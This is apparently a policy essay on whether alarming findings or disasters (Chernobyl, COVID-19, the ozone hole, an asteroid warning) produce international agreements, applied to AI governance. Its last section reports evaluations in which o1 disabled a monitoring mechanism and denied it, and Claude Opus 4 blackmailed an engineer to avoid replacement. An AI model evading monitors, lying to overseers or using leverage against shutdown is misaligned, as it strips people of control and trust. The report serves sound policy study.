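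Reactor operators organised themselves before governments agreed on safety rules. In May 1989 plant managers from around the world met in Moscow to launch the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). It borrowed the method of having operators review one another's plants from INPO, the body the American nuclear industry set up after Three Mile Island. Three Mile Island therefore had an international effect, but only because Chernobyl persuaded operators elsewhere to copy INPO.

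Governments also became more willing to let outsiders review their nuclear plants. Since 1982 the IAEA had offered to send teams to review how a plant was run, and up to 1985 most requests had come from developing countries. In 1986 four of the six requests came from industrialised countries. By the end of 1995 the agency had sent 79 missions. They went only where a government invited them, and they could only make recommendations.

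A binding treaty on nuclear safety took eight years. The IAEA's staff had argued for one since the 1960s without success. In September 1991 the German environment minister, Klaus Töpfer, took up the idea at a conference in Vienna, and Blix backed it. States adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, and it entered into force in October 1996. Each party must have an independent regulator, license and inspect its civilian power reactors, and upgrade an unsafe plant or shut it down. The parties meet at least every three years to review one another's reports on their compliance. By April 1997 the United States and Ukraine, the sites of the two accidents that had led to the treaty, had not ratified it.

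The convention contains no technical standards, although the IAEA already had a complete set. The agency began writing codes for reactor design, siting and operation in 1974, when its Board decided that they should only be recommendations. After the agency finished the series in 1986, members again refused to make the codes mandatory. The drafting group left them out of the convention because it feared that a treaty would freeze standards that needed frequent revision. This objection would be stronger for AI, where testing methods change much faster than reactor design.

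### Fukushima and the Swiss amendment

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and several reactors melted down. Some governments reacted more drastically at home than most had after Chernobyl. Japan shut down all its reactors, though it later restarted some, and Germany decided to close all of its own. That September the IAEA's members endorsed an action plan that asked states to reassess their plants and encouraged them to invite outside reviews, but it created no new legal duties.

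Switzerland went further and proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety so that new plants would have to be designed to prevent accidents and, if one happened anyway, to avoid long-term contamination of the surrounding land. Governments would also have to apply these aims when deciding how to improve existing plants, which could mean expensive refits for countries with many old reactors. Opponents, including the United States, also pointed out that ratifying an amendment would take years. In February 2015 a diplomatic conference in Vienna failed to agree on the amendment and instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety. Its principles contain much the same aims, and the parties promised to report on them, but the declaration is not legally binding.

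### Weighing the explanations

| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallout abroad | Negligible | Across Europe | Slight |
| Hidden from other states | No | For two days | No |
| Plant responsible | Known | Known once Moscow confirmed it | Known |
| IAEA available | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Text to start from | Eklund's proposals | Agreed guidelines | Treaties already in force |
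| First international response | Voluntary guidelines | Two conventions | Voluntary action plan |

Clear attribution cannot explain the difference by itself, since it was soon clear in all three cases which plant had failed. It may still have been necessary. The negotiators of 1986 needed to agree only on where the radiation had come from. Why the reactor exploded remained in dispute for years. Early accounts mostly blamed the operators, and an expert review in 1992 put more weight on the reactor's design. The negotiators could write a treaty about warnings without knowing the cause, but a treaty about reactor design would have required it. Similarly, states could agree to report dangerous behaviour by AI models before anyone understood its cause, but would find it harder to agree on which models to forbid.

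The IAEA had also existed all along, so its existence explains the speed in 1986 better than the decision to act. Its membership mattered a good deal, because every state with significant nuclear activities had belonged since China joined in January 1984. The United States had walked out in September 1982 in a dispute over Israel's credentials and returned only in February 1983. If Chernobyl had exploded that winter, Blix would have had to convene the talks without the Americans. AI has no comparable organisation, although several people have proposed one.

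The guidelines saved time in much the same way. Without them, 62 delegations probably could not have settled the details of contact points, costs and command in four weeks. The guidelines did not help with the issue of nuclear weapons, which the drafters resolved only when the United States changed its delegation's instructions.

Fallout fits the pattern best, because only Chernobyl spread much of it over other countries. Yet the physical harm outside the Soviet Union was small. Fischer cites a UN estimate that people in the worst-affected European region would receive an average extra dose of 1.2 millisieverts over seventy years, compared with about 170 from natural sources. Governments had instead experienced a lack of information, followed by confusion. They learned of the accident from a Swedish plant's instruments, and then set such different limits on contaminated food that strawberries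 could be legal in one country and banned in the next. The notification convention directly addressed their grievance about not being told. I would not expect an AI test result to create the same grievance if the developer published it promptly, but a government might feel much as Sweden did if it discovered that a foreign company had concealed a danger to the government's networks.

The role of Soviet politics is harder to judge, because there is only one case. A notification treaty would have been of little use without the Soviet Union, which had failed to notify other countries, and Gorbachev had reasons to look open. The Soviet Union also had only to promise a warning next time. Other governments wanted to rescue public confidence in nuclear power. According to the IAEA record, one delegate told the special session that the future of the industry was at stake. As with the liability convention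 after the Torrey Canyon, the remedy imposed little burden and most states could imagine needing it.

By the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, the agreements that required little of states were already in force. The remaining options were binding design rules of the kind states had been refusing since 1974. The weak response to Fukushima may therefore be due as much to the agreements Chernobyl had already prompted as to the lack of fallout abroad.

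Within five months of Chernobyl, states agreed on a channel for sharing information. Common standards took eight years, and they set general duties while leaving the technical detail voluntary. No accident has yet led to binding, externally verified limits on reactor design, even though IAEA inspectors routinely enter nuclear plants to check for diversion to weapons. An alarming AI result that stays inside a laboratory looks more like Three Mile Island than Chernobyl. If it followed that precedent, it would lead to domestic rules, an industry body and voluntary guidelines, which could be useful if something worse happened later.

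## Why did pandemics lead to slower and weaker agreements?

In December 2026, seven years after the first COVID-19 cases, the treaty that governments negotiated in response is still not open for signature. COVID-19 killed around seven million people, according to UN Geneva's *Nations adopt historic pledge to guard against future pandemics* (2025), far more than any other new disease this century. SARS killed fewer than a thousand people and led to binding rules in just over two years. Fallout that crossed borders seems to explain why some nuclear accidents led to stronger agreements than others, so pandemics, which cross every border, should produce strong agreements too. Almost any government can expect to need a warning or help, and the World Health Organization (WHO) has existed since 1948 to convene the talks.

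| Outbreak | What governments agreed | Time from first alert to adoption | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, 2003 | Revised International Health Regulations | 2 years 2 months | Yes |
| H1N1 influenza, 2009 | Framework for sharing flu viruses and vaccines | 2 years 1 month | Not on states, but companies sign contracts |
| Ebola, 2014 | WHO emergencies programme and fund, voluntary reviews | 2 years 2 months | No |
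| COVID-19 | Amendments to the regulations | 4 years 5 months | Yes, except on states that rejected them |
| COVID-19 | Pandemic Agreement | 5 years 5 months | Not yet in force |

### From SARS to Ebola

SARS, a severe respiratory disease, emerged in southern China in late 2002. DeLeo and colleagues report that it infected more than 8,000 people and killed more than 770. Chinese officials hid its extent for months. This broke no international rule, because the regulations then required states to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members vote, had asked for a revision in 1995, but progress was slow. Members finished the revision after SARS, and the new International Health Regulations took effect in June 2007.

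The revision replaced the short list of diseases with a general duty to report. A state must assess any urgent health event within 48 hours and, if it might become an international emergency, notify the WHO within another 24 hours. The WHO can also ask a government to confirm reports from doctors or the press. Its director-general can declare an emergency over the affected country's objections. These rules go further than the nuclear notification convention, which leaves the judgement to the country that had the accident. But a state that breaks the health regulations faces no penalty.

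The H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009 was the first emergency that the WHO declared under the new rules. In May 2011 the Assembly adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Under it, laboratories share flu viruses through a WHO network, and companies that use the network sign contracts promising vaccines, medicines or other help in a pandemic. The dispute behind the framework predated H1N1. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples abroad because foreign companies could use them to develop vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. The framework covers only influenza, so it did not apply when the same dispute arose over a coronavirus a decade later.

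The Ebola epidemic in West Africa infected more than 28,000 people. The WHO heard of it in March 2014 but did not declare an emergency until August. Its members responded with reforms that gave the organisation a contingency fund in 2015 and a single emergencies programme in 2016. Outside experts also began to review how ready countries were, because governments could easily manipulate their own reports. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* (Deol, Hannon and colleagues, 2025) notes that these reviews are voluntary and their use remains limited. Governments made no new binding rules, and money for preparedness fell once the epidemic had passed.

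### Two negotiations after COVID-19

On 31 December 2019, China told the WHO about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. Governments did not decide to negotiate a new agreement until 1 December 2021, at a special session of the World Health Assembly. The United States was openly hostile to a treaty and in January 2022 proposed amending the International Health Regulations, so two negotiations ran at the same time.

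Members agreed on the amendments faster. At first they could agree only to shorten the wait before future amendments took effect, from 24 months to 12. They then submitted more than 300 proposals and on 1 June 2024 adopted a much smaller set by consensus. The amendments add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and require each state to name an authority responsible for carrying out the regulations. They also create a committee of states to help with implementation, though it can't rule on whether a state has complied. Members rejected a proposal to let the WHO issue an alert before declaring an emergency.

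Eleven states rejected the amendments. Seven of them, including Germany and Canada, did so because their parliaments had to approve first, and they are expected to accept the amendments later. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States seem to have had political reasons. The United States had started the revision under an earlier president, but its health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., claimed that the WHO would be able to order lockdowns. Experts quoted in the fact-check *RFK Jr., HHS Wrong About WHO Power Under Updated Global Health Regulations* (2025) called this entirely untrue.

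The amendments nevertheless took effect for most of the world in September 2025. As South Centre (2025), a think tank of developing countries, notes, the WHO's constitution makes the amendments binding on every member that does not reject them by a deadline, while the treaty binds only members that ratify it. For AI, that would be an argument for letting an international body update technical rules that bind every government that does not reject them, though governments would first have to agree to give it that power.

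The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, a day after a committee approved it by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. Its 35 articles range from health systems to technology transfer, but Deol and colleagues report that negotiators removed even the word "compliance" and left states with a duty to report periodically. Another clause, reproduced in PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025), says the WHO gets no authority to impose lockdowns, vaccination or travel bans. The firmest commitment is that, in a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produce, at least half of it as a donation.

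### The unfinished annex

That commitment depends on an unfinished annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, which would settle how countries share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens and what they get in return. Governments postponed the annex in 2025 so that they could adopt the main text, but the agreement cannot open for signature until the annex is finished.

The two main camps are the European Union and an alliance of African and other developing countries. *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'* (Sassmannshausen and Cullinan, 2026) reports that the African group wants countries or regions to keep control of the data, and manufacturers to sign binding contracts with the WHO before they may use it. The group and its allies also want companies to pay a subscription, transfer technology and license others to make their products.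 The EU prefers open databases and several routes to access. Its chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, complained that an ideologically driven annex was holding the whole agreement hostage.

The negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2026, and the Assembly gave them another year. The Democratic Republic of Congo then had a fast-growing Ebola outbreak, which might have made the talks more urgent. But *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that, after the September round, delegates told the advocacy group Third World Network they saw no reason to rush. The ninth round ended on 13 November without an agreed text, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the new target as the Assembly of May 2027.

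The agreement needs 60 ratifications to take effect, and it has none because it is not yet open for signature. The WHO's only earlier treaty of this kind, on tobacco control, needed 40 ratifications and took 21 months from adoption to entry into force. If governments finish the annex on time and then take another 21 months, the Pandemic Agreement will enter into force in early 2029, nine years after the pandemic began.

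The United States, which was the WHO's largest funder, will probably not join the agreement. COVID-19 brought most governments into negotiations, but the United States left the WHO on 22 January 2026, and HHS's *Joint Statement by Secretary of State Rubio and Secretary of Health* gives the organisation's failures during the pandemic as the reason. In October the United States was one of three states to vote against a non-binding UN declaration on pandemics that 153 supported, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026).

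### Why so little came of so large a shock

A lack of attention cannot explain the slower and weaker agreements. DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions of new diseases in the New York Times and the Congressional Record from 1995 to 2020. A rise of one standard deviation in COVID-19 cases, about 1.7 million, was associated with almost 70% more entries in the Record and more than 300% more newspaper stories. (The real effects may be larger, since they appear to read the coefficients of a logarithmic model directly as percentages.) However, attention did not track the number of victims. For avian influenza, a rise of one standard deviation was only about eight cases, but it was associated with 32% more entries in the Record.

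The study that found COVID-19 did not meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event attributes the lack of reform to governments still coping with the emergency. That explanation probably matters more than whether the pandemic fit the definition. Between March and June 2020, the US Congress held only three series of votes, all on COVID-19. Its members worked from home, where they had fewer of the informal conversations through which legislators pick up ideas.

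The length of the crisis also hurt negotiations because it gave states time to develop grievances. SARS ended within months, before there was a vaccine to compete for. By the time governments agreed to negotiate a treaty over COVID-19, rich countries had spent a year buying most of the early vaccine supply. In the last week of November 2021, South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant, and dozens of governments responded by stopping flights from southern Africa. The special session on the treaty opened a few days later. A short convention on warnings might have passed in the summer of 2020, though governments would have had to negotiate it during the first wave.

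Unequal access to vaccines explains the present deadlock best, because it is what the negotiators are arguing about. Developing countries shared samples early in the pandemic and then waited longest for vaccines. Their samples are their main leverage, and they lose it once the genetic sequence is in an open database. Pakistan's delegate argues that countries will share quickly when they can see what they will get in return (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The agreements after SARS and Chernobyl were mainly about sharing information, while this one also covers scarce goods, and the companies that make them have an interest in the outcome. Something similar could happen with AI if countries without frontier developers ask for access to models, or to defences against them, in return for accepting common rules.

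Nobody has settled where the virus came from. In March 2021 a joint team of international and Chinese experts called a laboratory leak extremely unlikely, but the WHO's director-general said the idea needed more investigation. That July, China refused a second phase of the inquiry. In 2025 a WHO expert group found that the evidence leaned towards an animal source, but it couldn't rule out a leak because China had not supplied the data the group had requested. The dispute also damaged relations outside public health. After Australia called for an independent inquiry in 2020, China put tariffs on Australian barley and wine, officially because of dumping.

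The dispute over the pandemic's origin makes prevention harder to negotiate, since governments that disagree on whether a market or a laboratory was to blame will also disagree on which to regulate. It matters much less for the annex, because a country's claim to vaccines doesn't depend on how the pandemic began. With AI, governments could dispute the test result itself. If a Chinese institute reported dangerous behaviour in an American model, or the reverse, the developer would hold the records needed to check the finding, and its government might not let it share them.

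Rivalry between the United States and China explains some of the treaty's limits but not its slow pace. The United States, home to Pfizer, Merck and other large drug companies, left the talks, and *Implementation of the WHO Pandemic Agreement* treats its absence as a serious gap in any system for sharing medicines. China was not among the states that abstained in 2025. The annex remained stuck after the United States left, even though *The Trump presidency* argues that its exit made it easier to agree on fairer access. The main dispute is between Europe and developing countries. The US-China rivalry would probably matter more in AI, because most frontier developers are in those two countries.

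Having the WHO in place was not enough to overcome these obstacles, and its record became another. The IAEA had not run the reactor at Chernobyl, but the WHO was in charge of the international response to COVID-19 and took some of the blame for it. The WHO depended on China for information and on the United States for money, and each country suspected it of serving the other. Its working group on the annex also decides by consensus, though Colombia has pressed for the option of a vote, according to Third World Network. A vote could produce an annex, but the outvoted countries could still refuse to ratify it, and many of the manufacturers are in those countries.

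Scientists cooperated much faster than governments did. On 11 January 2020, eleven days after China's report to the WHO, a team in Shanghai published the virus's genome without official permission. The authorities closed the team's laboratory the next day. Anyone could use the sequence immediately, and the first human trial of a vaccine began on 16 March. Under the African group's model, a manufacturer would have to sign a contract before using such data, which might be fair to the country that shares it but could cause delays at the start of an outbreak.

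## Can a measurement bring states together before a disaster?

Most of the oil spills, nuclear accidents and epidemics had already done serious damage when governments met to discuss them. An alarming AI evaluation result is closer to a detection, meaning a measurement that reveals a danger before the worst harm occurs. Unlike a disaster that has already happened, a detected danger can turn out to be smaller than it first seemed, or not to exist, when new data comes in. A government that would rather wait can therefore always ask for more research. A detection also gives governments time to limit the harm, if they use it.

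The best-known example is the ozone hole. In the usual account, scientists discovered the hole in 1985 and blamed it on a family of industrial chemicals, which alarmed governments so much that they agreed two years later to cut production. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) gives roughly this account. If this account were accurate, it would be the best available evidence that a measurement alone can produce binding limits.

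### The convention that came before the hole

Ozone in the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-toxic chemicals used in spray cans, refrigerators, insulating foam and electronics factories. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs threatened the ozone layer. Because almost nothing destroys CFCs in the lower atmosphere, they drift up into the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. Chlorine is a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

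The prediction that CFCs would deplete the ozone layer came from laboratory chemistry, and nobody had observed it in the atmosphere. It still had a large effect in the United States, where consumers turned away from CFC sprays and Congress enacted a partial ban in 1977. Then interest faded. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that in the early 1980s the US National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of eventual ozone loss to 2–4%, from the 10–15% scientists had previously believed.

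Diplomats kept working on a treaty anyway. The draft listed in the *Vienna Convention Final Act* (1985) was the fifth revision by a group of legal and technical experts under the UN Environment Programme. States adopted the Vienna Convention on 22 March 1985. It committed them to research, monitoring and the exchange of information, and to "appropriate" measures that it did not specify. They had discussed controls on CFCs but could not agree on any. According to *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), a student essay that draws on a book by the chief American negotiator, the conference also set 1987 as the target for a binding protocol.

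The paper reporting the ozone hole, *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985), appeared two months later. It presented measurements from Halley, a British research station. According to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, by 1984 the spring ozone layer there was only about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades. Models at the time had predicted little change for at least ten years. Jonathan Shanklin at first thought the finding was peculiar to Antarctica and of purely scientific interest.

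| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their hypothesis |
| March 1985 | States adopt the Vienna Convention |
| May 1985 | Farman and colleagues report the ozone hole |
| September 1986 | American industry accepts international controls |
| December 1986 | Formal talks on a protocol begin |
| September 1987 | States adopt the Montreal Protocol |
| October 1987 | An Antarctic expedition points to chlorine as the cause |
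| March 1988 | An international panel confirms it |

States had adopted the Vienna Convention and planned the Montreal Protocol before the paper reporting the ozone hole was published. AI Impacts lists the convention among the results of the ozone hole, as the common story does, but the dates rule this out.

### How much did the hole matter in Montreal?

The Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then cut it to half of the 1986 level by 1999. DeSombre (2000) points out in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* that no earlier global environmental treaty had dealt with a problem that was still only theoretical. The protocol belongs near the top of the four-step scale of coordination because states gave up something valuable before anyone could show that they had been harmed.

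When states signed the Montreal Protocol, nobody had established what caused the ozone hole. Scientists were considering three explanations, some of them natural. The expedition that pointed to chlorine was still flying over Antarctica during the final negotiations and announced its first results about two weeks after the signing. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, plays down the hole's influence on the talks. In his testimony to the US Senate, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), he said most scientists had considered the hole an anomaly because it did not fit the models. Thirty years of measurements over the populated parts of the world had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone. But Benedick does not say that the hole had no influence, and a negotiator has some reason to credit an agreement to foresight rather than alarm.

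Robert Watson, the NASA scientist who ran the international ozone assessments, gives a similar account of the American side but a different one of Europe. In Grundmann's *Interview with Dr. Robert Watson* (2015), Watson says the ozone hole was "irrelevant on paper" to the US government, which had already decided to push for a protocol, but he believes it was very important for the Europeans, though he calls this a personal deduction. He had shown politicians satellite images of a hole the size of Antarctica while warning them that its cause was unproven. He feared that governments would use the hole to justify the treaty and then learn that it was natural, which would have discredited the treaty. He therefore advised the Americans to take the position they would have taken without the hole. An AI agreement that rested on one spectacular test could be discredited in the same way if someone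 later found a flaw in the test.

There is better evidence that the hole made the problem seem more urgent. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, argues that it changed how people pictured the problem, from a fabric slowly wearing thin to a sudden breach, and focused policymakers' attention because nobody had expected it. Maxwell and Briscoe go further, saying that the policy stalemate broke in the spring of 1986 while the scientific dispute was getting worse. They call the hole a political trigger, even if it was not a scientific one. At the time, American environmental groups were demanding immediate cuts, and one campaigner compared the coming emergency with Chernobyl.

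This urgency is harder to find in Europe, where it was most needed because the European Community (EC), then twelve countries, was the main opponent of controls. Grundmann (2002), in *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists*, found only two reports on the subject in the German press in the weeks before Montreal, against eight in the New York Times alone. Pressure from the United States may explain more of the EC's shift towards controls. The US government lobbied through its embassies and sent scientists abroad to make the case. American environmentalists were so effective in Britain that in April 1987 the British government asked the State Department to restrain them. The hole presumably strengthened their argument, but they were pressing for a policy that the United States had chosen for other reasons.

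On this evidence, states would probably have agreed on a protocol in the late 1980s without the discovery of the ozone hole, though perhaps a weaker or later one. The discovery had its clearest effect after Montreal, once scientists had explained the hole. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported that CFCs and related chemicals were responsible for the hole and that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had also declined. NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, a timeline, puts the northern losses at 1.7 to 3%. Earlier that month the chairman of DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, had refused three senators' request to stop making CFCs. Three weeks after the refusal, the company announced that it would stop.

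Governments moved almost as fast, by the standards of treaties. The parties replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 1996 in industrial countries. They could do this because the protocol was already in place when the alarming explanation arrived, and it let a two-thirds majority tighten the schedule for chemicals on its list. Such a change bound every party six months after notification, including those that had voted against it. The list eventually grew from eight chemicals to more than ninety.

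### Why industry gave way

It is only partly true that DuPont already had substitutes waiting, a common explanation for the protocol. DuPont's chemists had identified several candidates by the late 1970s, but all were either too toxic or too expensive, and the company stopped funding the research when the threat of regulation receded. Watson thought this complacency had delayed substitutes by perhaps a decade. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, and no customer would pay that while CFCs remained available.

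In 1986, industry therefore had a reason to want regulation and some confidence that it could develop substitutes within about five years. CFCs had become a poor business in the United States, where the ban on sprays had left factories with too much capacity. European firms went on selling CFCs for aerosols and gained market share. DuPont expected to do better in a market for costlier, more specialised chemicals, but only governments could create that market. Its managers also believed that strict domestic rules were coming anyway, so they preferred rules that applied to their European competitors too.

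DuPont's scientists had their own reasons for concern. Two of them began reviewing the evidence in June 1986 and concluded that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Their models resembled those in a 1985 report by the World Meteorological Organization, which had not predicted the hole. In September the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a coalition of about 500 American producers and users, announced that it accepted international controls, and DuPont followed. Maxwell and Briscoe consider DuPont's decision the critical moment of the controversy. They also list the hole among the pressures behind that decision, so the hole and industry's change of position are not completely separate explanations.

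The remaining opposition in Washington came from inside the government. In early 1987 the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, and officials from several other departments again questioned whether the science justified controls. Records published by the National Security Archive suggest that an economic calculation did much to defeat them. That May, President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that a freeze and a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths in the United States, with benefits roughly a hundred times the costs. A further 30% cut would prevent another 78,700 deaths and also seemed worth its cost. The council was sceptical at first, which probably made its figures more persuasive. In late June Reagan approved every position the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency had recommended.

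The State Department also argued that if the talks failed, the courts would probably force the agency to regulate CFCs in the United States alone. A domestic rule, or the prospect of one, gave American companies a reason to want an international rule, as with double hulls for oil tankers.

The negotiators were also lucky that the problem was small. Five companies in four countries dominated world production, and CFCs were a small part of the cost of a refrigerator or an air conditioner. Frontier AI is also concentrated in a few companies and countries. But DuPont could expect to sell more profitable substitutes once governments restricted CFCs. An AI developer would have the same incentive to support limits only if they created demand for safer systems that it was well placed to supply, and a general cap on capability would not obviously do that.

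### An asteroid and a number agreed in advance

The ozone negotiators had not agreed in advance how much ozone loss would require action, but astronomers who track asteroids do have an agreed threshold. On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile detected 2024 YR4, an asteroid between about 40 and 90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city. Astronomers calculated that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. In late January 2025 the estimated probability passed 1%, the level at which the International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, had agreed to issue a warning. The network notified the United Nations, which passed the warning to its member states. The estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February and was below 0.01% a week later.

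A rise followed by a collapse may look like a mistake, but it is what a near miss normally looks like. Astronomers never know an orbit exactly. For a given date they calculate a long, narrow strip of positions where the asteroid might be, and the chance of impact is roughly the share of the strip that the Earth covers. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that every position on the strip is equally likely:

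- If the strip is 1,270,000 kilometres long and the Earth, about 12,700 kilometres wide, lies on it, the probability is 12,700 ÷ 1,270,000, or 1%.
- New observations shorten the strip to 420,000 kilometres. If the Earth is still on it, the probability rises to 12,700 ÷ 420,000, or about 3%, although the asteroid's actual path has not changed.
- Further observations shorten the strip to 150,000 kilometres, and the Earth is no longer on it. The probability falls to practically zero.

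If the estimates are sound, about 99 of every 100 warnings issued at a 1% risk of impact will be false alarms. Without a prior agreement, astronomers could expect to be accused of scaremongering if they announced a 1% risk, and of a cover-up if they waited for certainty. The agreed threshold meant they did not have to choose. Governments also could not easily claim that the warning served somebody's interests, because the network had set the threshold before anyone knew which asteroid would reach it or which countries lay under its path. Several groups, including NASA and the European Space Agency, calculated the risk separately from shared observations and got similar answers.

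The procedure required very little of governments. A second body, the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, brings together space agencies, including those of the United States, Europe, China and Russia. Under its criteria, it was to start considering options if an asteroid larger than about 50 metres had a greater than 1% chance of hitting Earth within fifty years. It discussed 2024 YR4 at a meeting in February and decided that it was too early to recommend a mission. Even if it had recommended one, no state would have had to build a spacecraft, pay for one or evacuate anybody. States also have not settled who may deflect an asteroid, and a failed attempt could move the point of impact from one country to another.

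The arrangement had taken years to prepare. Former astronauts and other specialists had called for an international procedure in the 2000s. A UN subcommittee was discussing their recommendations in Vienna in February 2013 when an asteroid exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured about 1,500 people. The General Assembly welcomed the recommendations that December. They had been written before the explosion, just as the text of the nuclear notification convention existed before Chernobyl.

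An AI threshold that triggered only a warning from states could work similarly, though several people have proposed thresholds with stronger consequences. But nobody owns an asteroid or hopes to profit from it, and anyone with a good enough telescope can check its position. The company that owns an AI model may lose money if the evaluation result is bad, and it usually controls access to the model.

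### Scientists who warned about their own field

Sometimes the danger comes from research itself, and the researchers understand it best. In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. The experiments suggested that it could evolve to spread more easily among them, and the methods might also help someone make a dangerous virus on purpose. This resembles an AI capability finding, since the researchers demonstrated the danger by creating it.

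Scientists responded first. In December 2011 an expert board that advises the US government recommended that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The next month 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which they extended to about a year. Participants at a WHO meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication after a delay. Both papers appeared that spring and summer, after the board changed its mind.

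Governments responded mostly with national measures and did not agree on common limits for such experiments. The United States introduced a policy in March 2012 for reviewing federally funded research on fifteen dangerous pathogens and toxins. The Netherlands required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending the paper to an American journal, and granted it. The American government took a stronger step only in October 2014, when it stopped new funding for certain work on influenza, SARS and MERS. By then federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and flu samples and found forgotten vials of smallpox. The ferret experiments had already given officials a reason to pause funding, but they did so only after these accidents. They lifted the pause in 2017.

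The warning about mirror life came much earlier in the technology's development. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but life on Earth uses only one form of each main kind. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that such an organism might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells. The group thought making one was at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody try and that funders not support the work.

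Again, scientists and their institutions did most of what followed. Researchers held conferences on which work to restrict, since mirror molecules that cannot reproduce may be useful as drugs. A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium in 2025, but it can only advise. In the first year after the warning, states adopted no binding international rule, although a ban would have required them to give up almost nothing, because no company was selling mirror bacteria and no army depended on them. This may be partly because the scientists' restraint had made the matter seem less urgent. Voluntary restraint is a much less reliable substitute for government action in frontier AI, where a developer that pauses can lose customers to one that does not.

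## What did alarming AI findings change up to the spring of 2026?

Governments' first big reaction to advanced AI followed the launch of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By one estimate, it had 100 million users two months later. Specialists learned fairly little from it, since OpenAI had been selling access to similar models for months. But ministers could try it at the same time as everybody else, a feature it shared with Birkland's focusing events and one that test results usually lack.

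In June 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a summit on AI safety, which met at Bletchley Park that November. The United States and China signed the summit's declaration. Britain and the United States each announced a government institute to test AI models, and the summit commissioned an international scientific report on AI risks. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to link such institutes in a network, and sixteen companies promised to publish risk thresholds. ChatGPT counts as a trigger because most of this would probably have come much later without it, but it led only to statements and the beginnings of channels for sharing information.

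The EU and the Council of Europe also adopted binding texts in these years. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and report serious incidents, and the Council of Europe's convention covers AI and human rights. Neither limits how capable a model may be. Work on both began before ChatGPT was released, and ChatGPT influenced the act's rules on general-purpose models more than it influenced the decision to legislate. By the Paris summit of February 2025, the mood had changed. The US vice president, JD Vance, told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and the United States and Britain declined to sign a non-binding declaration.

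### Deception, blackmail and biological risk

Two months before the Paris summit, the London evaluator Apollo Research reported that several models schemed against their overseers in tests. In one test, OpenAI's o1 was given a goal to pursue above all else, then found information that it would be shut down for pursuing it. It tried to switch off a monitoring mechanism in about 5% of runs and usually denied this when questioned.

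Anthropic published two more alarming findings when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. In one test, the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company, where emails showed that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs, even when the emails described its replacement as sharing its values, though Anthropic had deliberately left it few other options. Anthropic also could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so it applied the stricter safeguards its own policy required. OpenAI took a similar precaution for biological risk with its ChatGPT agent that July.

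Governments did very little in response. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had opened a newspaper article against the ban with the blackmail test, but its opponents in the Senate talked mostly about children, artists and states' rights. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 called for stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders, but this may not have been a response to the biological findings, because President Trump had already ordered a revision of the screening rules on 5 May.

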